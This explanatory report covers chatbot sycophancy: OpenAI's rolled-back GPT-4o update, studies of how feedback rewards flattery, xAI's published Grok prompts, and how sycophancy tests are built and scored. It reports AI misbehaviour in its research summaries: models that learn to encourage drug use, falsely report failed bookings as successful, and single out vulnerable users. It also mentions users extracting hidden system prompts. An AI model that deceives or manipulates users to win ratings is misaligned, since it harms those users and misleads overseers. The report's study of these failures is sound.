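- give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction when it uses feedback, and refine its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy;
- treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good;
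- add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- give more weight to expert spot checks, and in some cases let volunteers try an "alpha" version before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
- give users more control, for example through a choice of default personalities.

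Most of these promises concern how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. Only the first directly addresses the rewards that OpenAI blames for the sycophancy, and whether it works depends on how the company measures long-term satisfaction. If OpenAI used return visits, it might repeat the mistake, because the people who tried HH came back more often. The trial was short, and some of them might eventually have tired of the praise, but the result shows that a chatbot can get people to return without serving them well.

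The promised extra personalization could itself make models more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added user profiles, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by between 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model OpenAI had rolled back. The users were invented, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Letting users choose a blunter personality could reduce inappropriate agreement.

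### Why user ratings can reward flattery

Researchers had warned about this problem well before April 2025. A 2022 Anthropic study, quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback "does not train away sycophancy and may actively incentivize models to retain it". In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they studied. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, they also found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

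Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, came closer to what OpenAI later did. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and behaved well in most of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model to produce more conversations like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones, then repeated the cycle. Their training method uses ratings of single answers rather than comparisons between two, so it suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that companies collect.

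Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users described a temptation such as drug use and rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. When a software error prevented a travel booking, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see them. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

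The researchers had designed these users to reward bad answers, so the result partly reflects that design. They therefore ran a more realistic version in which most users rated the model sensibly and only a few were gullible or overdependent. Even when these vulnerable users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them from background details and gave harmful answers mainly to them. A company that looked only at average ratings could easily miss this. The manipulative models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

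*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a later paper by Itai Shapira and colleagues, examines how often a reward favours agreement over correction. The team took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeable replies had the higher average score.

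They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, but more truthful on the rest, which were the majority. A company that looked only at the overall result could therefore miss the increase in sycophancy.

ChatGPT's ratings may be especially prone to this bias because the person who rates an answer also wrote the question. Someone with a mistaken belief tends to mention it in the question and then prefer the answer that agrees with it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a separate rater would be less likely to share the misconception, though they haven't tested this.

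Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data offer some support. The strong preference for validating mistaken moral or interpersonal claims came from real users of a model-ranking site. It was only 3.4 points among crowdworkers whom Anthropic had asked to imagine they had written the questions. The two groups saw different conversations and had different instructions, so the gap could have other causes. Much of the general preference for agreement is also harmless, since the ranking site's users preferred more validating answers by 14.2 points when the factual claim was correct. A model trained on such choices might still learn to agree with users in general, including when they are wrong.

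In one experiment, training on preferences made a model only marginally more sycophantic. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) compared an open model before and after reinforcement learning by having both versions comment on 100 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. However, the reward model used in the training had learned from synthetic data, which may differ from the ratings of real users.

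*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest evidence against blaming human preferences for sycophancy. The study used three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. It tested whether each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, or was too protective of the user's self-image when giving advice. In all nine comparisons (three models on three tests), the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

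These results conflict with OpenAI's explanation less than they might seem to. Yang and colleagues ask where a model's sycophancy comes from, whereas OpenAI had to explain why one version of GPT-4o was much more sycophantic than the last. A model can learn most of its sycophancy early on and still become more sycophantic when its developer adds a new reward. The study's three models were all small, and none learned from ChatGPT's live ratings. Some of their example answers came from larger models that had already had preference training, so human preferences may have influenced the small models indirectly.

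But the findings and GG's behaviour both suggest that OpenAI couldn't solve the problem just by removing the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A developer can make a model sycophantic simply by trying to make it friendlier. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by about 11 points when the question included one of the user's beliefs.

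Replacing users with an automated judge carries a similar risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model on rules that promoted 20 such values, and again on rules that promoted their opposites. After 10 training steps, the models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained to promote the opposites. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 2.95 points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random included some that increased sycophancy and some that reduced it.

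## Publishing the system prompt

Prompt publication means that an operator publishes its own system prompts and any changes to them. xAI promised to do this after Grok's "white genocide" replies in May 2025, when nobody outside the company could see what someone had added to Grok's instructions. The record of changes matters as much as the current text, because a prompt can run to thousands of words and a reader who wants to know why a chatbot's answers changed needs the previous version for comparison.

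### Leaks, self-reports and specifications

Outsiders often obtain prompts that the operator hasn't published. Users coax chatbots into reciting them, and companies sometimes expose them by mistake. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes how Grok's website revealed the instructions for a set of characters, including one meant to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. A leaked prompt may be genuine, but the operator hasn't confirmed that it is or committed to publishing the next version.

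A chatbot's own account of its prompt is less reliable than a published copy. In July 2025, an anonymous user asked Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version of Grok, to show its system prompt. It said it couldn't, and agreed when the user suggested that its instructions forbade it. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, first took this as a retreat from xAI's openness, then added that it might be a display fault, because the prompt seemed to contain formatting tags that the website couldn't show. When another user worked around the tags and got some text out, Willison pointed out that Grok might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web. He concluded that nobody outside xAI could tell. Repeating the request helps a little. When Willison extracted the prompt for ChatGPT's "study mode", he tried several approaches and got the same text each time, which is unlikely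 if the chatbot is making it up.

Unlike a system prompt, which the company places before each conversation, a model specification guides training. OpenAI's is about 28,000 words long, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies' safety practices by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. OpenAI uses it to guide the people who judge answers for training, and has taught some models to reason about it before they reply. A company can publish either document without the other. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec but not ChatGPT's system prompts, while xAI has published prompts but, as far as the institute could find, no detailed specification.

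The institute also says that, for full prompt transparency, a company should release the exact prompts in its deployed systems, keep a version history and explain its main design decisions. Even Anthropic, whose transparency the institute calls industry-leading, leaves out the text that describes Claude's tools.

### The argument for publication

AI Futures Project wrote its essay soon after the May incident, and urged companies to publish their prompts and governments to consider requiring it. Its case depends on five claims, though the essay argues for only some of them:

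1. Someone who wants to slant a chatbot's answers in a hurry will do it through the prompt.
2. The text the company publishes is the text the chatbot receives.
3. Somebody outside the company reads it.
4. Readers can tell from the wording roughly what it will do.
5. The prospect of exposure puts people off making the edit.

The essay focuses mostly on the claim about haste, which it bases on how slow training is. A company has to write a specification, have researchers and AI systems turn it into thousands of questions and answers, and then train the model on good and bad answers to each question. The rest of the argument is a brief assertion that, once a prompt is public, companies "can't do this without everyone knowing and judging them appropriately".

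AI Futures Project worries less about the May replies, which it calls comical, than about edits that users wouldn't notice. It thinks February's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk was potentially more sinister. A later Grok might subtly guide people on X towards pro-Musk opinions, or ChatGPT might respond to a sad user by recommending a particular brand of antidepressant. It also imagines a future specification that tells a superintelligent system always to obey the company's chief executive, even when an order conflicts with the system's ethics. It wants outsiders to be able to object to such an instruction in advance.

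A company could publish one prompt and use another. The essay argues that companies could also lie about car emissions or the calories in cookies, but that most don't, despite some scandals, because regulators, investors, journalists and customers punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence. It also calls for legal protection for whistleblowers, so that an employee who knows of a secret specification can safely report it and the company can face charges such as securities fraud.

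That reply works only if someone knows that the published text is false. A food company has to measure the calories before it prints the label, but a software company can publish an out-of-date prompt because nobody remembered to replace it. Regulators would then have no lie to punish, and whistleblowers would have no conspiracy to report.

Because bias can also be added in training, the essay proposes that companies publish the specification too. It argues that releasing every detail of training would be impractical, and that nobody could sort through it all anyway. Where a specification contains something dangerous, such as a list of bomb-making techniques the model must never mention, the company could black out the passage and have outside experts confirm that it hides nothing improper. Publishing the specification helps when a company's stated intentions are objectionable, but it helps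 much less when training produces behaviour the company never intended, because the specification will then describe a better-behaved model than the one people are using.

A footnote to the essay adds that someone may have inserted the South Africa instruction through a peripheral tool, in which case prompt transparency "would be a red herring".

### When the published text wasn't the live text

xAI's repository had been public for less than two months when Grok began praising Hitler. On July 10, Willison gave his "best guess" at the cause. He picked out the published lines about media bias and politically incorrect claims. Two days later, he had to add a correction, because xAI had blamed instructions that weren't in the published history.

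Willison's guess was reasonable, and the published edit may well explain some of the replies from the weekend before the old instructions returned. But he had no way to know that Grok was receiving a second set of instructions. Incomplete publication can mislead people in a way that secrecy doesn't, because people who see a plausible cause have less reason to look for another.

xAI updated the repository by hand, a process Willison called "clearly not adequate for the job". He recommended that xAI have the repository update itself whenever a new prompt went live.

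Because xAI updated the repository manually, publication would probably have missed the May edit that led the company to adopt it. Someone who bypassed code review at 3:15 in the morning was very unlikely to copy the new prompt to GitHub afterwards. The repository would have kept showing the approved prompt while the bot on X followed a different one.

Automatic publication would have worked better in May, provided it drew on the live system. Readers would have seen the inserted wording, which xAI never released, instead of relying on Grok's version of it. They could also have checked whether the instruction was in Grok's own prompt or had gone to another model that prepared material for it. The replies were so strange that users noticed them within hours, so publication would have been more useful for explaining the fault than for detecting it. It would have been more valuable in February,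 when the edit suppressed certain sources and many users would have had no reason to suspect anything.

Automatic publication can still miss instructions if it copies the wrong text. In July, code upstream of the bot added the old instructions, so an accurate daily copy of the main prompt file might not have included them. To rule this out, a company would have to publish the complete prompt its software assembles in production, with users' messages removed, or let an auditor compare a sample of production prompts with the public file.

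xAI used its repository to better effect a few days later. Grok 4, then newly released, had been searching X for Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and Gaza. According to a notice Willison reproduced, xAI found that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then looked for what Musk or the company had said so that it could align itself with them. xAI published a new instruction that Grok's answers must come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Willison could link to the exact change and compare it with the company's explanation. If that explanation is right, though, a reader of the earlier prompt would have found no order to consult Musk. The published change documented the repair of a habit that had come from the model.

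### Who reads prompts, and what they can predict

Some people read published prompts soon after they change. At 10:53 a.m. Eastern time on July 8, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in Fortune that users blamed new instructions about media bias for Grok's rightward tilt. xAI didn't switch the bot off until more than seven hours later. Those users had noticed the edit within about three days, though xAI would blame a different edit for the worst replies.

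In other cases, people may not look until something has gone wrong. In January 2026, Grok was producing sexualized images of women and children, and one researcher estimated that it was generating over 6,000 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* drew on safety guidelines that xAI had published on GitHub. They prohibited helping anyone who clearly intended to create child sexual abuse material, but they also instructed Grok to assume good intent when users asked for images of young women, and not to take words like "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning that someone was underage. Most people would see the danger in that wording as soon as they read it, but it got wide attention only after the scandal, about two months after xAI had last updated the guidelines. Publishing them gave reporters good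 evidence of what xAI had told Grok to do, but it didn't prevent the images.

It is harder to judge an instruction such as July's line about politically incorrect claims, which required them to be well substantiated. A reader might expect it to produce a few blunt statistics. Another programmer, Ian Bicking, argued in a comment Willison quoted that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. If he is right, the same sentence can be fairly safe in one model and dangerous in another. Anyone who wants to know its effect has to test it on the model.

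### The New York Times experiment

In 2025, New York Times reporters tested Grok through its API, which lets programmers use a model directly, and supplied the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. They asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. They examined thousands of answers (WBUR, 2025), so they must have collected many to each question. This matters because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

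One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, which included an instruction to be politically incorrect, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". Between those dates, Musk had publicly rebuked Grok for telling an X user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support, and had promised a fix.

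A prompt edit could change an answer just as sharply within days. On July 8, Grok said there are "potentially infinite" genders. By July 11, under new instructions not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two.

By July 11, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions (at least 21), especially those on government and the economy. About a third of the answers (around 14) had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted on FlowingData, a blog about data and charts. The Decoder says only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which understates the result, since those answers had moved in the opposite direction from the one Musk wanted.

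The experiment supports the claim that people in a hurry to change a model's behavior edit its prompt. WBUR reports another example. Grok had named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of his own preoccupations. Nobody retrains a large model overnight, so the fix was probably a prompt edit. The Times also tested a version of Grok sold to businesses without these political instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The prompts therefore probably account for much of the slant in the public version.

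The leftward shifts suggest that reading a prompt is not enough to predict what it will do. Someone shown only xAI's edits would probably have predicted a general move to the right, which would have been wrong for about one question in three. The Times still needed the prompt history, because without the old versions it would have had nothing to test. Publishing prompts is more useful to readers who can run them than to those who can only read them.

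Running old prompts on a later model isolates the effect of the wording, but it can't fully recreate an earlier Grok, because the model X users spoke to at the time may have answered differently. A reconstruction from the published history also leaves out the old instructions that came back on July 7, which xAI blamed for the worst replies. A question sent through the API arrives without the thread of posts that the bot on X would have received, and hateful threads were part of the problem in July. Even the "unprompted" model may have had some instructions, because xAI's repository includes short texts that the company adds in front of API requests. The comparison between published prompts is still valid, but the figures shouldn't be read as a record of what users saw.

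### Whether exposure deters

Publishing a system prompt can deter only people who expect it to embarrass them. An employee who secretly adds a political instruction has good reason to fear discovery, but Musk had complained publicly on X about Grok's politics and presented the changes as improvements. By July 15, xAI knew that journalists were reading its prompts, and it had removed the "politically incorrect" line a week earlier amid worldwide criticism. That day it still brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers, The Decoder reports.

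In the months after May, no reporter found a published instruction as crude as February's order to protect Musk and Trump. Publication may have deterred such instructions, or anyone who wanted one may have learned to put it somewhere other than the public file. AI Futures Project would reasonably count it as a gain that xAI was at least making its political edits in the open, because Grok's users could learn that the company had told it to distrust the press. But some had hoped that publicity would keep xAI from making such edits, and it did not.

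### Who publishes now

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with regularly publishing the full prompts used across its Grok products. Five months later, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab that published its chatbots' prompts. These statements conflict unless xAI had stopped publishing its prompts in the meantime.

The repository's dates suggest that xAI had more or less stopped updating it. xAI's GitHub page still listed the last update as September 2, 2025 when other projects on the page had updates as recent as October 24. The institute's summer 2026 index, which collected evidence until June 3, dates the latest update to December 2025, so at least one more followed. A May 31, 2026 copy of SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, also puts the last change six months earlier and rates the project's responsiveness as "Inactive".

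Grok's prompt probably changed during the half year without updates to the repository. The institute lists prompts in the repository for Grok 3 and Grok 4, but the model it was assessing was Grok 4.1. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection of extracted prompts, has one for Grok 4.2. So by the middle of 2026, people who wanted recent Grok instructions were relying on leaks again, a year after xAI had promised to make leaks unnecessary. The company hadn't taken the old files down, and the institute's 2026 entry still describes xAI's releases as regular, although the date just below that description contradicts it.

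The other seven companies in the index published no system prompts for the deployed models the institute assessed. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. Several companies do publish prompts for coding tools, usually because they have released the tool's whole source code.

| Company | Chatbot prompts (June 2026) | Coding-tool prompts, as noted by Willison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Published and current, without tool descriptions | Withheld for Claude Code (June 2025) |
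| xAI | Published, last updated December 2025 | None noted |
| OpenAI | None | Published for Codex |
| Google | None | Published for Gemini CLI (June 2025) |
| Mistral | None | Published for Vibe (December 2025) |

Anthropic has committed to publishing the prompts for its website and mobile apps, and the index lists 13 models, several with more than one version. The commitment doesn't cover the API. Other companies may also add text to prompts sent through their APIs. In August 2025, Willison found that GPT-5 knew the date even when a programmer's instructions didn't mention it, so OpenAI must have been adding at least the date. Another user extracted what looked like the rest of the added text, including a setting for how wordy answers should be, but Willison couldn't confirm it.

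Publishing a system prompt can matter even when nothing has gone wrong, as the prompt for Claude Opus 5 shows. In August 2026, Willison pointed out a passage about US export controls, which had led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models from June 12 to July 1. Anthropic instructs Claude in the passage to confirm the facts and give a fair account without offering opinions. Anthropic has an interest in how its chatbot describes the company's dealings with the government, and because the text is public, anyone can judge whether the instruction is fair.

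### What publication would have shown about GPT-4o

The fault in OpenAI's April 2025 update was in the model's weights. The system prompt stayed the same, so even if OpenAI had been publishing ChatGPT's prompts, comparing the versions from before and after the update would not have explained why the chatbot had begun to praise bad business plans.

Outsiders compared the prompts using leaked copies. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison (2025) asked whether anyone had captured the text before and after OpenAI's Sunday-night patch. The user elder_plinius, well known for getting chatbots to break their rules, had both versions, and Willison put them side by side. The old prompt included the line about matching the user's vibe, while the new one instructed ChatGPT to be warm but honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

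Willison's later correction made clear that he had compared the faulty model's ordinary instructions with a temporary repair. The comparison had made it look as though OpenAI had found the bad sentence and replaced it. The mistake resembles his first guess about Grok that July. Both times he could see a suspicious line, but the main cause, according to the company involved, was somewhere he couldn't look.

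An official, dated history of ChatGPT's prompts would have helped Willison avoid this. It could have shown at once how long the suspicious line had been there, which would have directed attention to the model itself. It could also have confirmed when OpenAI made its repair, although by then users had been complaining for two days and an OpenAI employee had announced the patch. Willison wished that OpenAI would publish its prompts, as Anthropic does, so that nobody had to extract them. That is a good reason to publish them, but publication wouldn't have warned anyone before the update reached users. A note saying that OpenAI had changed how it trained the model would have been more relevant.

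### The goblin instruction

A year later, the public did learn of a training problem from a published prompt. On April 28, 2026, the week after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, people were sharing a line from the prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The line, which appeared twice in the prompt, told the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

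Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* explains that OpenAI itself posted the Codex system prompt on GitHub when it made the code for Codex's command-line version public. The file also contained prompts for earlier models, and Random Chaos' *OpenAI's Codex system prompt bans GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, notes that these did not include the goblin ban. Readers could therefore infer that OpenAI was suppressing something new. However, OpenAI had published the prompt for only one product, and ChatGPT users still had no official text to consult.

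Readers could tell from the line that there was a problem, but not what had caused it. Gizmodo considered whether OpenAI had planted the creature words to detect tampering with the model's instructions, but thought random words would have worked better. Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Barron Roth, a Google employee, then posted what appeared to be logs in which a GPT-5.5 assistant had said "goblin" several times in a day. Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons". On April 29, OpenAI published its account of the reward that had favoured creature words. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that the company felt it had to explain because so many people were talking about it.

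OpenAI's staff had known for months about ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI says it first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in a check of its verbal habits. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. With GPT-5.4, the habit became obvious enough that the company investigated again, and some users noticed it too.

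The investigation depended on data no outsider had. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The reward responsible tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

The passages of the Nerdy prompt that OpenAI later quoted call for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness, but don't mention any creatures. A reader might have predicted whimsy from them, but probably not goblins. Removing the prompt wouldn't have been enough to stop the creature mentions either, because as they increased during training with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers produced without it. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it reused some of the model's own answers as examples in later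 training, which taught the model the habit again.

OpenAI's account ends with a command that lets users start Codex without the goblin instruction. The command is a joke, but it also lets outsiders see how the model behaves without the repair, which they could not do with GPT-4o.

A published line in a system prompt can alert the public to a defect that the developer has kept quiet, but only if the developer has noticed the defect and tried to suppress it in the prompt. In April 2025, OpenAI didn't write its instruction against flattery until the Sunday night when it decided that its model was misbehaving. By then, ChatGPT's users had been telling the company about the problem all weekend.

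## Testing behaviour before release

After withdrawing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its pre-launch checks. A behavioural evaluation scores a model's responses to a fixed set of inputs, so a developer can compare the old and new versions to see whether the answers have got worse before releasing the new one.

OpenAI had several kinds of checks in April 2025, and a flattering model could get through all of them.

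| Check | What happens | How flattery can get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural evaluation | Software puts the same questions to each version and scores the answers | None of the questions invite flattery |
| A/B test | Some users get the new version, and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users | Users may like being flattered |
| Expert hands-on testing | Experienced staff talk freely with the model and report anything odd | An impression that something is "off" is hard to weigh against good numbers |
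| Safety test against malicious users | Testers try to get help with something harmful | A user who wants praise isn't asking for anything the model should refuse |

Safety tests and sycophancy tests can both use fixed questions and automatic scoring, but they require different responses from the model. In a safety test the model should refuse a malicious user's request for something it shouldn't provide, while in a sycophancy test it should help a sincere but mistaken user by disagreeing. A model could therefore pass a safety test by refusing every request for bomb-making instructions and still fail a sycophancy test by telling the candle seller to sign the lease.

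### How a sycophancy test works

The simplest kind of test checks whether a model changes a correct answer to suit the user. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, credits Sharma and colleagues with the first formal version. A developer could run one like this:

1. Ask a question neutrally, such as "Which planet is the hottest?" The correct answer is Venus.
2. Keep the question only if the model gets it right. If the model already believes the answer is Mercury, its agreement with a user who thinks so too isn't evidence of sycophancy.
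3. Start a new conversation and ask again with a wrong opinion attached: "I'm pretty sure it's Mercury, because it's closest to the Sun. Which planet is the hottest?"
4. Record whether the model switches to Mercury.
5. Repeat this for hundreds of questions, and divide the number of switches by the number of questions kept.

If the model answered 400 questions correctly and switched its answer on 40 of them, its switching rate is 10%. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses another version of the test, in which the user objects after the model gives the correct answer.

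Some answers change even when the user states no opinion, so a careful tester also asks the neutral question twice. If 10% of answers change after the user states an opinion and 3% change when the neutral question is repeated, the opinion accounts for about 7 percentage points of the 10%.

A test that reads like an exam could also make a model seem more independent than it is with users. In *Sweet Talkers*, Kim and Khashabi found that models are much more likely to give way to a user's view when it comes as feedback in a conversation than when the same exchange looks like an evaluation task.

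*BASIL* (2025) raises a more basic objection to counting switches: the user's opinion may be evidence. Suppose a model thinks answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%. The user favours B, and users are twice as likely to favour B when it is right as when it is wrong. The odds of A to B change from 60 to 40 to 60 to 80, so A has only a 43% chance and the model should switch. If the model had started 95% sure of A, the same opinion would leave A at about 90%, and the model should keep its answer.

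A tester can avoid most of this problem by asking questions with settled answers that the model knows well. But people asked ChatGPT many questions that don't have settled answers, such as whether to quit a job or confront a sister.

### How many questions a test needs

Suppose a model's switching rate rises from 10% to 16% after an update. Whether a developer can tell this from chance depends on the number of questions. The standard error measures how much the difference between the two rates would typically vary if the developer repeated the test with new questions of the same kind. With n questions for each version, it is:

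√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84) ÷ n]

With 400 questions, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so the 6-point rise is about 2.5 standard errors. With 100 questions, the standard error is 4.7 points, and the same rise is about 1.3 standard errors. Researchers usually want a difference of at least roughly two standard errors before treating it as real, so the smaller test could easily miss the change.

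| Questions per version | Standard error | A 6-point rise, in standard errors | Chance the test detects a true 6-point rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.7 points | 1.3 | 24% |
| 400 | 2.4 points | 2.5 | 72% |
| 650 | 1.9 points | 3.2 | 90% |

Even a 400-question test would miss a true rise of this size more than a quarter of the time, because the measured rise will sometimes be smaller than the true one.

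Giving both versions the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that out of 400 questions, both versions switch on 24, only the old version switches on 16, and only the new one switches on 40. The rates are still 10% and 16%, but the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.8 points. Almost any model will switch on some questions, and comparing the versions question by question keeps those questions from adding noise.

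A larger change takes far fewer questions to detect. If the rate jumped from 10% to 40%, the difference would be about 3.7 standard errors with 50 questions.

### What the published tests count as sycophancy

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three models, including GPT-4o, would change their answers to maths and medical questions when the answers were disputed. It recorded sycophancy in 58.19% of cases, but only 14.66% of cases involved a change from a right answer to a wrong one. In most of the other sycophantic cases, the model replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Yang and colleagues, who used the same test, focused on the right-to-wrong changes because moving to a correct answer isn't clearly an error.

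*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy in advice, where there is often no correct answer for the model to abandon. It counts a response as sycophantic if it does too much to protect the user's self-image, which can mean validating the user's feelings, avoiding clear guidance or accepting a doubtful premise. In one example, a user had been pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. GPT-4o replied that the user wasn't in the wrong and seemed to sincerely want to understand the relationship.

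Much of their material comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers took 2,000 posts where readers had judged the poster to be at fault, and compared each model's response with the top-voted human comment. Another model graded both responses for each kind of sycophancy. A model's score is its rate minus the human rate, so a model that validates 70% of posters when humans validate 20% scores 50 points.

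Reddit commenters can be harsh, so a chatbot that is kinder than they are isn't necessarily sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues accept that the ideal behaviour is an open question. This matters less for a developer comparing two versions, because the human rate is the same for both and cancels out.

They also separated sycophancy from an unusual moral outlook. They took 1,591 disputes in which readers had sided with the person posting, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's side. A model with odd but consistent values would favour the same person in both versions. On average, the 11 models they tested told both people that they weren't in the wrong in 48% of the disputes.

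A third approach is to count how often a model endorses what the user has done or plans to do, including when the action could hurt someone. Cheng (2025) calls this the action endorsement rate. In the published version of that study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including in cases involving deception or illegal behaviour.

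These tests mostly use short exchanges, but a chatbot can reinforce a false belief gradually. Spiral-Bench, by the AI researcher Sam Paech, simulates 30 conversations with an impressionable user and scores how safely the model responds. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4, according to The Decoder.

The choice of test can reverse how models rank on sycophancy. In SycEval, GPT-4o was the least sycophantic of the three models and Gemini the most. In ELEPHANT, GPT-4o scored high and Gemini had the lowest scores overall. The two studies used different versions of both models, which might account for some of the difference. But Syco-bench found only weak relationships between its four tests, even though it ran them on the same models. Those tests measure whether a model sides with the user over a friend, shifts its position towards the user's, prefers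 an idea because it is the user's, and plays along with delusions. A company that relies on one test may be measuring only a small part of the problem.

It is also unclear how well any of the scores match what people would call sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five main ways of measuring it in the research they reviewed, and criticised researchers for not studying how people perceive the answers. ELEPHANT's automatic grader did match the majority view of three expert annotators at least 83% of the time on 450 examples. That is good enough to detect a large change, but as many as one grade in six could be wrong.

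Neither ELEPHANT nor SycEval tested the GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew. SycEval (Fanous et al.) used a version from May 2024, and ELEPHANT (Cheng et al.) used one from November 2024. The withdrawn version was in general use for only a few days, so outsiders had little time to test it.

### Scores for OpenAI and xAI models

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and presented it as less sycophantic than its predecessors. A third-party leaderboard, Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's main model and 4 for its slower "thinking" model, where lower is better. The figures probably come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the report on a model's testing that a developer publishes at release. The leaderboard doesn't identify the version of GPT-4o or give the test questions.

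Cheng and colleagues' independent results for GPT-5 are more mixed. In this table, higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| ELEPHANT measure | GPT-4o (November 2024) | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validates a poster readers judged to be at fault | 76 points above humans | 45 points above humans |
| Avoids giving that poster clear guidance | 87 points above humans | 25 points above humans |
| Accepts that poster's framing | 34 points above humans | 41 points above humans |
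| Accepts an unsupported assumption | 34 points above a 50% baseline | 45 points above a 50% baseline |
| Tells both sides of a dispute they aren't wrong | 40% of disputes | 22% of disputes |

GPT-5 was much less likely than GPT-4o to soothe people or hedge, but more likely to accept a doubtful premise. If someone wrote that their partner didn't care about them, it might give brisk, practical advice that took the claim for granted. On general advice questions, though, GPT-5 accepted the user's framing less often than GPT-4o did.

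During the rollback, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned in Fortune (2025) that training a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid sycophancy that people would notice. GPT-5's scores are consistent with that worry, but they can't confirm it because OpenAI changed so much between the two models.

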